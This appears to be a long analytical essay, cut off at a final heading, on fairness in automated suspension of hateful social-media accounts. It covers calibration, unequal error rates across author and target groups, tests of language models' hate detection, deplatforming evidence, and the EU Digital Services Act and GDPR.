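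Suppose a platform reviews 100 reported accounts in each of two groups. In both groups, the evidence would separate 60 accounts with a 90% chance of being hateful from 40 with a 10% chance. The platform uses this evidence for group A but ignores it for group B, where it assigns every account the group's average probability.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 60 score 0.9, 40 score 0.1 | 100 score 0.58 |
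| Hateful accounts | 58 | 58 |
| Suspended at a threshold of 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| Innocent users suspended | 6 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Precision | 90% | 58% |

The platform suspends every innocent user in group B, even though the score is calibrated, the threshold is the same for everyone and the two groups have behaved identically.

Discarding information can also protect a group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues construct a score that ignores evidence about white defendants, so that it rates the dangerous ones as average. White and black defendants labelled "average risk" both reoffend 20% of the time, as calibration requires. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had done this deliberately.

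A platform could accidentally produce calibrated scores that hide unfair treatment. A classifier that can't distinguish a reclaimed slur from an abusive one may give both the same middling score, and that score may be correct on average. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), nobody can detect such a problem from scores and outcomes alone, and classifiers are often calibrated by default when their data include enough features that predict group membership. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a platform has taken care.

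A high threshold limits the damage to innocent users but doesn't prevent it. At a threshold of 0.9, the platform in the example would suspend nobody in group B, and 58 hateful accounts would stay active. But another group might have 100 accounts with a 0.98 probability of being hateful and 30 with a probability of 0.70. If the platform scored them together, all 130 would get about 0.92 and be suspended, including 11 that belong to innocent users. If it scored them separately, it would suspend only the first 100, two of which belong to innocent users.

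Coarse scores also distort the order in which reviewers see accounts. If reviewers started with the highest scores, they would review 60 accounts from group A before any from group B. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that a ranking can be unfair even when the score is calibrated and separates the two classes equally well in both groups.

The best remedy is to use better information, and Elzayn and Goldin offer a mathematical reason to expect it to help. They prove that, for a score that is calibrated over the whole population,

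miscalibration between groups + gaps in average scores = mean squared error × difference in group share

The gaps are between the two groups' hateful accounts and between their innocent accounts. The weight of each term on the left depends on how many accounts from both groups it covers. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, which is 1 for a hateful account and 0 for any other. The last factor is one group's share of all hateful accounts minus its share of all innocent ones. A more accurate score has a smaller mean squared error, so it leaves a smaller total to divide between the two gaps.

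That total is a poor measure of fairness, though, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge. In the example with 100 accounts per group, hateful users in group A score higher on average than those in group B (0.84 against 0.58), and innocent users in A score lower than those in B (0.21 against 0.58), yet the total is zero because the weighted gaps offset each other exactly. The platform therefore has to look at each gap separately.

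### Calibrated for which groups?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) challenges the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for people in different groups. Everybody belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. Which group's frequency applies to an individual is an old question in probability theory, known as the reference class problem.

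In Hu's example, everyone in the table has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how often the outcome occurs for each combination of race, age and sex, with equal numbers of people in each.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
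| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

Emily is a white woman of 20. Her chance is 80% judged by her race, her age or both, 67.5% judged by her sex, and 70% judged by all three together. The score is calibrated by race, but we can't tell from that which figure to believe about Emily. Checking more groups can't entirely remove the difficulty, because any imperfect score is miscalibrated for at least one group, the people it gets wrong.

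Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up the probability directly and would not need calibration to reassure us. The problem affects error rates too, since a group's false positive rate is not the risk of any one member, just as 80% is not Emily's. Hu accepts that calibration may still be useful for comparing groups or finding faults in a system, but it can't guarantee that Emily's own score is right.

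The difficulty is easier to escape when a platform judges past conduct. A platform can read what Emily posted, whereas nobody can look up whether she will commit a crime in the future. Once a careful reviewer has established whether her posts are hateful, it no longer matters how often similar users post hate. This remedy fails when competent reviewers disagree about the posts, and a platform that suspends people on the score alone never uses it.

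For automatic decisions, the closest thing to an answer is multicalibration, which makes a score accurate for many overlapping groups at once. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta has used on hundreds of models. Developers supply features such as age and country rather than a list of groups, and a program searches for combinations of features and scores where the predictions are too high or too low. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until they stop improving on data it hasn't trained on. On 11 public data sets, the method reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by 56% on average, but it made hardly any difference on two.

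Tax and colleagues mention content moderation as a field where calibration is important, but this doesn't establish that Meta uses the method for suspensions. The method could expose the coarse scores in the earlier example if its features included the evidence the platform had ignored. It would then find that some of the group B accounts that scored 0.58 were 90% likely to be hateful and others 10% likely.

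Multicalibration can't correct for a group that its features don't reveal. Hedden describes a case in which the coins are unmarked, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The predictions can be calibrated only if they take account of the room, and he would rather do that than give up calibration. A platform faces the same choice if a word signals hate three times as often in one community as in another. The platform may not know who belongs to which community, or may not be allowed to record it. Multicalibration also learns from labels, so if annotators have misread a dialect, it will adjust the scores to match their mistakes.

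## Who is harmed when hateful accounts are missed, and should misses be equal?

When a platform misses a hateful account, the account's holder benefits and the people it attacks are harmed. The platform can therefore compare its false negative rates across groups of account holders or across groups of targets. If the rates are equal across groups of holders, hateful users in every group are equally likely to keep their accounts. If the rates are equal across groups of targets, the platform misses the same share of hateful accounts whether they attack women or Muslims, for example. An account that attacks both counts in both groups.

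Suppose two groups of authors, A and B, each have 100 hateful accounts, of which 50 attack women and 50 attack Muslims. The table shows how many of these accounts two invented classifiers miss.

| | Missed by classifier 1 | Missed by classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, attacking women | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Group A, attacking Muslims | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Group B, attacking women | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
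| Group B, attacking Muslims | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| False negative rate by author | A 40%, B 40% | A 10%, B 50% |
| False negative rate by target | women 60%, Muslims 20% | women 30%, Muslims 30% |

Classifier 1 treats the author groups alike, but it is bad at recognising hate against women and misses three times as many accounts attacking women as accounts attacking Muslims. Classifier 2 is bad at recognising hate in group B's language, but it protects both targets equally.

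The two kinds of gap are easy to confuse when author groups attack different people. If 80 of group A's 100 hateful accounts attacked women, and 20 of group B's did, classifier 1 would miss 52 accounts in A and 28 in B. The difference would arise because the classifier misses accounts that attack women more often than other hateful accounts, but an audit by author group would make the platform appear to favour A.

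### What the theorem implies for each

Chouldechova's theorem applies fully to author groups. In the earlier example, keeping precision and false positive rates equal meant missing 40% of hateful accounts in one group and 70% in the other.

For target groups, only the false negative rate has an obvious meaning. If the platform wrongly suspends someone who posts recipes, that account attacks nobody, so the mistake doesn't belong to any target group. The theorem relates a group's false negative rate to its false positive rate and precision. Without those two measures for each target group, it doesn't stop a platform from missing the same share of hateful accounts for every target, however common each kind of hate is.

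A platform could define the other measures by running a separate classifier for each kind of hate. Suppose 2,000 of a million accounts attack women and 1,000 attack Muslims, and each classifier has a precision of 90% and misses 40% of the accounts it should catch. The first wrongly flags about 133 accounts and the second about 67, so the false positive rates are 0.013% and 0.007%. The theorem requires this difference, but it is harmless in itself, because both rates are calculated over almost exactly the same innocent users rather than over two separate groups.

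A platform could instead sort accounts by the groups they write about, whether hatefully or not. The theorem would then apply in full, and unequal error rates could matter because people who write about a group often belong to it.

### Whose attackers do language models miss?

The fairest way to compare misses across groups is to change only the group a sentence targets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) did this with 421 sentence templates from *HateCheck*, each filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models from Chinese developers judged the sentences, and all four did very well overall. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

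Those gaps look small because the models missed few hateful sentences overall. But Hy4 missed roughly 9% of the hateful sentences about women and 1% of the same sentences about everyone else, so the ratio is large.

The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Such explanations may not reveal what drove a model's decision, but the pattern suggests the models apply a narrower idea of hate when the targets are women.

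Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic shrank the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants. Its output sometimes gave that omission as the reason. A platform's own list of protected groups could create the same kind of inequality.

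*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and also found that detection was worst, or close to it, for hate against women. The average AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.57 for hate against women, 0.58 for black people and 0.59 for Muslims, compared with 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. The lowest scores are too close together to rank those groups. Women and black people are well-known targets of hate, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain their low scores.

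Asking a model to take the target's point of view may help it recognise hate. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), models told to answer as a member of the targeted group recognised hate more accurately than models told to answer as an outsider, for all six minorities tested.

These tests concern single posts, but a strike system can magnify differences in misses, as it does with wrongful removals. Suppose two users each write 40 hateful posts in a year, and ten strikes end an account. The software catches 30% of the first user's posts, which attack one group, and 20% of the second user's, which attack another. If its mistakes are independent, the first user escapes suspension about 20% of the time and the second about 73%.

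### Training a model to treat targets equally

To measure misses by target, a platform has to know whom each account attacks. In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) present a model that identifies which groups a post is directed at or about, whether or not the post is toxic. They argue that moderation distributes a good, protection from toxic posts, so gaps in false negatives between groups can be unjust to the people targeted.

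They used 135,556 posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled for seven racial and ethnic groups. About 22,000 concerned black people, but only about 2,000 each concerned Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Ordinary training rewards a model for doing well on the common groups, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for unequal errors:

training loss = overall error + λ × sum of squared differences in error between each pair of groups

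A larger λ gives more weight to equality. The results were measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of posts about a group that the model finds and the share of other posts that it correctly leaves out.

| Training method | Black | Native American | Largest gap among the seven groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 65.0% | 21.9 points | 77.3% |
| Aimed at equal false negative rates | 85.3% | 73.9% | 11.4 points | 80.5% |
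| Penalty for every pair | 83.9% | 79.0% | 5.5 points | 82.0% |

The penalty helped the neglected groups a great deal but made results three points worse for black people. On a second data set, it cut the largest gap from 11.0 to 5.2 points without changing the average. The method that targeted only false negatives found more of the relevant posts than ordinary training did, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%.

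Gupta and colleagues also proved an impossibility result of their own, about equal error rates and equal accuracy. It follows from writing accuracy as

accuracy = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR)

If two groups have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the model's accuracies for them differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (FPR − FNR). In one example, a model misses 20% of the posts about each group and wrongly includes 30% of the others. Its accuracy is 75% for a group that is the subject of half the posts and 71% for a group that is the subject of a tenth.

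Their conclusion that the two criteria are compatible only if base rates are equal or the model guesses at random is too strong. The difference is also zero whenever the two error rates equal each other, so a model that gets 10% of each kind wrong is 90% accurate for every group. The conflict also doesn't affect balanced accuracy, the measure used in their experiments, because groups with equal error rates always have equal balanced accuracy.

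Equal balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee equal miss rates. A model that misses 10% of the hate against one group and 30% of the hate against another can have the same balanced accuracy for both if it has a higher false alarm rate for the first. A platform that cares about misses therefore has to compare miss rates directly.

The experiments show that a model can learn to recognise targets more evenly, but not whether it can also detect hate against them more evenly. In earlier work on detecting toxicity itself, De-Arteaga, Lease and their co-authors improved fairness by at most 1.5% over the next-best method, according to Texas McCombs' *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI*.

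### What does suspending a hateful account achieve?

The harm of a miss depends partly on how much good the suspension would have done. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), both Meta employees, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. These people had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, which fell by nearly half an item, or roughly 10%, after the removals. They also saw less hate from other sources, so the loss of the removed members' own posts doesn't explain the whole fall.

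The people who had viewed the organisation's posts most reacted at first by viewing and posting more hate, but within two months they were doing less of both than they otherwise would have. The study used Facebook's classifier to identify hate, so the results leave out any kind of hate that the classifier tends to miss.

The best evidence on individuals concerns celebrities. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, for hate and other violations. A year later, the bans had reduced Google searches for the influencers by an estimated 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43%. Both measures cover the whole internet, so the influencers had not simply taken their audiences elsewhere.

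Some banned users become more hateful on other platforms. In *Banned*, Mitts (2021) tracked people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a platform popular with the far right that does almost no moderation. In the 90 days after Twitter suspended them, 745 active Gab users scored 17% higher on an index of hate on Gab. But hate on Gab was rising anyway. Compared with users Twitter did not suspend, the increase was between 6% and 11%, depending on the comparison group, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The effect over the first 30 days was larger and more certain, at 10% to 17%.

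Other studies of migration found similar results. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay on Gettr, a rival platform, than people who used both. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, found that after Amazon stopped hosting Parler in 2021, its users became 11 to 16 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe platforms on a given day, and their total use of such platforms did not clearly fall. They warn that banning individuals may have different effects from closing a whole platform.

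Followers can also stay united without their leaders. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang analysed 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right group that Twitter removed in 2018, and found that these supporters lost little cohesion.

People targeted by hate still benefit when it moves to Gab if they and most of their acquaintances never use Gab. Mitts notes that Britain First, an anti-Muslim group with over 1.8 million Facebook followers, could not attract as many on Gab and Telegram after its ban. The benefit is smaller if the move makes violence more likely, since violence planned on Gab can harm people who never use it.

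Nearly all this evidence is about leaders, organisations or committed extremists. An ordinary hateful account with 50 followers probably does much less harm, unless it sends abuse directly to its targets. A false negative rate counts both kinds of account equally, so a platform should also estimate how many people see the posts of the accounts it misses.

### Is a miss easier to repair?

Defenders of a high threshold can argue that a platform has other ways to deal with a missed account. It can delete the account's posts as it finds them, show them to fewer people, or suspend the account later. But a wrongly suspended user's losses may be permanent.

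Platforms may not make these repairs. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the *HateDay* work to 540,000 tweets from the same day in 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets, including those that called for violence, were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than harmless ones. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate, although one hateful tweet may not have justified suspension. Twitter removed scams far more often, so it was capable of stricter enforcement.

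Later checks may not catch a missed account either, because a classifier that fails to recognize a kind of hate will tend to miss it every time. In Wang and Song's test, Hy4 often missed both a hateful sentence and its respelled versions. Three checks that each missed 40% of hateful accounts would together miss only 6.4% if their errors were independent, but they would miss more if they tended to miss the same accounts. Repeated checks therefore help least when a model regularly fails to recognize hate against a particular target.

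Some harm from misses is also permanent. Deleting a post doesn't help someone who has already read it, and a threat left online may end in violence. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case faced that danger until Meta acted.

The harm from wrongful suspensions varies as well. Meta restored the No Kings account after 90 minutes, but the account was down during a national protest. Camille Hanson's appeal failed. Even reinstatement may not restore an audience. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no clear difference between temporary and permanent bans in how far attention fell, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The influencers they studied had also broken platform rules, so the estimates cannot show how an innocent user would fare.

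Wrongful suspensions and missed accounts do differ in harm, but the difference depends on what the platform does. Quick appeals make wrongful suspensions less harmful, and prompt deletion of hateful posts does the same for missed accounts. A platform that neglects to delete those posts can't use deletion as a reason to tolerate missed accounts.

### Safety as a condition of free expression

Failing to suspend hateful accounts can restrict their targets' speech as well as endanger their safety. People who expect abuse may post less, avoid certain subjects or leave the platform. Thomas and Wahedi cite research linking exposure to hate speech with less civic engagement and less participation in public debate. On this view, wrongful suspensions and missed hateful accounts both restrict expression, and a platform that wants to protect free speech has to count both.

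How much weight this adds depends on how many people a typical hateful account silences. The threshold of 0.9 in the earlier examples treats one wrongful suspension as being as bad as nine misses. If each missed account drove one person off the platform for as long as a suspension would last, the two errors would suppress about the same amount of speech, and the threshold should be nearer 0.5. If it took nine missed accounts to drive one person away, 0.9 would be about right. The research cited by Thomas and Wahedi establishes a link, but not how many people each account silences. That number probably differs greatly between an account that insults strangers every day and one that posts slurs to a few friends.

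A person who leaves a platform because of abuse still has an account and can return. This is a reason to count such a departure as somewhat less serious than a wrongful suspension, but not to ignore it.

### Should misses be equal?

The case for equal false negative rates is stronger for target groups than for author groups. People attacked by hateful accounts have broken no rule, and they can reasonably object if the platform makes less effort to protect them than to protect others. Suspended hateful users have little reason to complain if other hateful users escape suspension. A gap between author groups still deserves investigation, because it may reveal biased enforcement or leave the people attacked by one group less protected.

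Even so, equal miss rates would not make targets equally safe. If 10,000 hateful accounts attack one group and 1,000 attack another of the same size, and the platform misses 40% of each, the first group still faces 4,000 accounts and the second 400. The platform may have good reason to work harder at catching accounts that attack the first group.

As with false positive rates, the better aim is to bring down the highest miss rates. The simplest method is for the platform to lower the threshold for posts about a badly protected group, but this can lead it to suspend members of that group. GLM-5.3-Flash, another of the models that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of those 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to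 challenge it. A lower threshold would probably cause more mistakes of both kinds.

Human reviewers can find more hate without that drawback. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested were too unreliable to use alone, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so the scores can help reviewers decide what to read first. In a simulation, preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful English tweets cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

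The same simulation suggests that some of the largest inequalities come from staffing. With the number of moderators the platform had reported for each language, review prevented a meaningful share of engagement with hate in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Hiring more reviewers who can read those last three languages would probably help the people attacked in them more than adjusting a threshold would.

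## How would a platform apply its choice within the law, and check that it holds?

A platform that has chosen a fairness criterion still has to set a threshold. By the rule given at the start, a platform that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a miss should suspend an account only if the probability that it is hateful is above 0.9. A ratio of four to one would give a threshold of 0.8, and 19 to one a threshold of 0.95.

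This threshold is the minimum score for suspending an account, while precision is an average over all suspended accounts. Suppose a platform suspends accounts whose scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Its precision is 90%, but the accounts scoring near 0.8 have about a one in five chance of being innocent. Suspending them makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is at most about four times as bad as a miss. A platform that considers it nine times as bad should review accounts that score just above its threshold and check that about 90% of them are hateful in every group.

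### Ways to equalise an error rate

Suppose the platform uses a threshold of 0.9 for everyone and finds that innocent users in one group are twice as likely as other innocent users to lose their accounts. The most direct correction is to raise that group's threshold, perhaps to 0.95, until the false positive rates match. This spares the group's accounts that score between 0.90 and 0.95, of which about 12 are hateful for each innocent one. By its own nine-to-one standard, the platform should suspend those accounts. Accounts that score 0.93 would also be kept in that group but suspended in the other, and the platform would have to know or guess the group of every account it scores.

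Sometimes no single threshold gives the right rate, because many accounts share the same score. Suppose a platform wants a false positive rate of 0.067%, but a limit of nine strikes gives 0.08% and a limit of ten gives 0.05%. It can reach its target by applying the nine-strike limit to a random 57% of accounts and the ten-strike limit to the rest. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) explains that ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used program, mixes thresholds this way. But two users with nine strikes each may then get different results by chance, which would be hard to justify to the one who loses an account. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the program produced different results on identical runs until the researcher fixed its source of random numbers.

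Better training data can reduce errors without giving anyone a different threshold. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested models trained with counterfactual examples, which are copies of sentences with one social group swapped for another. The largest gap in error rates between identity groups fell from 53 percentage points to between 11 and 36, depending on how the researchers made the copies. Even in the best result, the error rates are far from equal, and someone has to pay for the extra data and check it. But the platform doesn't need to know anything about the user when it decides on a suspension.

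### What recent tests of group thresholds found

The most useful recent test is in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which applied the program ThresholdOptimizer to data on crime, lending, education and health. When set to equalise the share of each group that a model flagged, the program narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases with initial gaps above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases with initial gaps below 5 points.

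Most of the failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and those tiny groups determined the reported gaps. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when the researcher chose the thresholds on data that the model had not been trained on.

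The evidence on small gaps is weaker because it comes from only four cases, all in lending. The gaps are also calculated by subtraction, which makes a doubled risk look negligible when hate is rare, so this evidence isn't a good reason for a platform to do nothing.

A more worrying result came from a loan model that had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but did so by raising the share flagged in every income quarter from under 4% to about 40%, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

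The likely reason is that the program was also set to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives the two error rates equal weight. This would be a very bad goal for a platform. In a group of a million accounts where 1% are hateful, one percentage point of the false negative rate is 100 accounts, and one point of the false positive rate is 9,900. Maximising balanced accuracy would therefore allow up to 99 wrongful suspensions to catch one more hateful account, which amounts to a threshold of 0.01. A platform that uses such a program has to weight each kind of mistake by the actual harm it does.

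*Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections that an organisation can apply to an early warning system bought from a vendor. One method tuned a single threshold to balance fairness against accuracy, and at the highest weights on fairness the threshold ended up close to where it started. Another fitted a separate model to each group's scores and also changed almost nothing for the larger groups. Two of the six implementations applied their corrections to a group that was already better off, because they used group size to decide which group was disadvantaged. Installing a fairness tool therefore doesn't show that anything has improved. Someone has to specify which group is worse off and then measure the results.

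### Making each mistake cheaper

A platform can also reduce the harm of its mistakes by using milder penalties. In an invented example, missing a hateful account causes 1 unit of harm, and a 30-day posting ban prevents half of that harm.

| | Harm if the account is hateful | Harm if it is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Ban it from posting for 30 days | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suspend it permanently | 0 | 9 |

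If *p* is the probability that the account is hateful, leaving it alone has an expected harm of *p*, the temporary ban 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), and permanent suspension 9(1 − *p*). The temporary ban does the least harm when *p* is between 0.67 and 0.94. Without that option, the platform would permanently suspend the account when *p* is above 0.90 and leave it alone below that. Adding the temporary ban therefore lets the platform act against more hateful accounts while permanently suspending fewer innocent users.

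Human review can also help by reducing wrongful suspensions in both groups. In the earlier example, groups with base rates of 1% and 2% had 667 and 1,333 innocent accounts flagged, along with 6,000 and 12,000 hateful ones. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clear 5% of the hateful ones. The platform then wrongly suspends 133 people in the first group and 267 in the second, and precision rises from 90% to about 98% in both. Innocent users in the second group still face twice the risk, as Chouldechova's equation implies, but the difference shrinks from 666 people to 134. Reviewing all 20,000 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours.

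Review has this effect only if the reviewers are equally accurate with both groups. Suppose they clear 80% of innocent accounts in the first group but only 40% in the second, because they misread its slang. They will then wrongly suspend 133 people in the first group and 800 in the second, and the risk ratio will rise from two to six.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The most detailed law on these decisions is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024. It limits how a platform can suspend people and gives them ways to object, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion.

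Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation rules, including their use of algorithms and human review. They must enforce those rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for the fundamental rights of everyone involved, including the suspended user and the people that user attacked. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) connects false positives to freedom of expression and false negatives, which leave discriminatory content in place, to non-discrimination. Both rights are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On this reading, a platform that reported only one kind of error would show its effect on only one of the two rights it must balance.

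Article 17 entitles a suspended user to a statement of reasons. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to make them. These requirements don't apply to the original suspension, so software may suspend the account as long as people are involved in deciding the complaint.

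Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and only after a warning. The platform must consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were, and what the user seems to have intended. Considering the share gives prolific users a safeguard that a fixed strike limit lacks.

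The duty to warn applies only to suspensions for manifestly illegal content, and a lot of hateful content breaks a platform's rules without being manifestly illegal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. A user suspended under those terms without a warning would have to argue that the platform had acted disproportionately under Article 14.

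### What platforms disclose under it

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Commission later issued a standard template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations found). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use it, which cover the second half of 2025.

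| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reports an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, although its systems miss almost half of all violations.

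The platforms also seem to have measured different things. If all three figures describe the same items, and a share *p* of those items break the rules, then

1 − accuracy = *p* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

Solving for *p* gives less than 1% for Facebook, about 1% for YouTube, 75% for X and 96% for TikTok. It is implausible that 96% of TikTok videos break its rules, so TikTok probably tested its systems on content already under suspicion. Recall on such content doesn't show how much the systems miss elsewhere. Snapchat's figures are inconsistent, because a system with its precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least about 89% on any set of items, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported. It may have averaged its figures across countries or taken them from different samples.

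These figures include every kind of violation, and they cover content rather than accounts. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, platforms must also publish the number of users they suspend for misusing the service, but that number does not show the error rate.

Article 42 is the closest the law comes to a comparison between groups. It requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Even a complete breakdown would not reveal a higher error rate for a dialect, an ethnic minority or a political group within one language.

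Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work for Meta, add in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the law neither defines accuracy nor requires a platform to set a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that were not reversed on appeal, then improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

### Data protection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing an account probably has such an effect on someone who earns a living through it, but this is less clear for a casual user. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person explain their side, contest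 the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 may still apply if a human approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each flagged account and almost never disagrees with the software probably wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement.

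Article 9 of the GDPR makes it hard to compare groups, because it generally forbids companies to process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The Court of Justice has held that this includes data that reveal such a trait indirectly, so a platform can't avoid the rule by inferring ethnicity from dialect or politics from the accounts someone follows.

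The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, which did not include content moderation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this permission to other systems and amending Article 22 of the GDPR.

A platform could ask volunteers to state their ethnicity, but a panel drawn from all users would be too small to measure wrongful suspensions. If 1% of a group of a million people joined, the classifier in the earlier example would flag about 67 of them, seven of them wrongly. The platform would do better to ask a random sample of the users it has flagged, though people who have just lost an account may not want to answer. Tests on matched sentences, such as Törnberg's comparison of dialects, need no personal data, but they can't show how many real users a bias affects.

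### May thresholds differ by group?

In the EU, a platform probably could not lawfully use a different threshold for each ethnic group. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services available to the public, which probably include social media. It allows almost no exceptions to its ban on direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of race or ethnic origin. A user suspended at a score of 0.93 would have a strong case if the platform had spared people of another ethnicity with the same score.

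The platform could answer that the directive allows "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity. That argument would be stronger if the platform had evidence that its classifier made more mistakes with the group or that suspensions harmed it more. It would be weaker if the only reason for the higher threshold were a difference in base rates, since the threshold would then protect hateful accounts as well as innocent users. I know of no ruling on suspension thresholds that would settle this.

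The Court of Justice has been wary of group statistics in insurance, a related field. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, it struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums indefinitely when their average risk differed.

A single threshold may also be indirect discrimination if it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the platform can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A platform would struggle to show that the disadvantage was necessary if it knew its classifier misclassified posts in that group's dialect and could have retrained it at modest cost.

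American law gives platforms much more freedom to decide whom to suspend. But a civil rights law of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts, so a threshold that depended explicitly on race could be risky there too. Hellman argues that American law permits more use of race inside algorithms than people often assume, particularly to make predictions more accurate. Her argument applies better to a classifier that learns what a word means in different communities than to a threshold that a platform raises only to equalise an error rate.

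In both places, it is safer to use group data to find errors and then correct the labels, training data or rules for everyone.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

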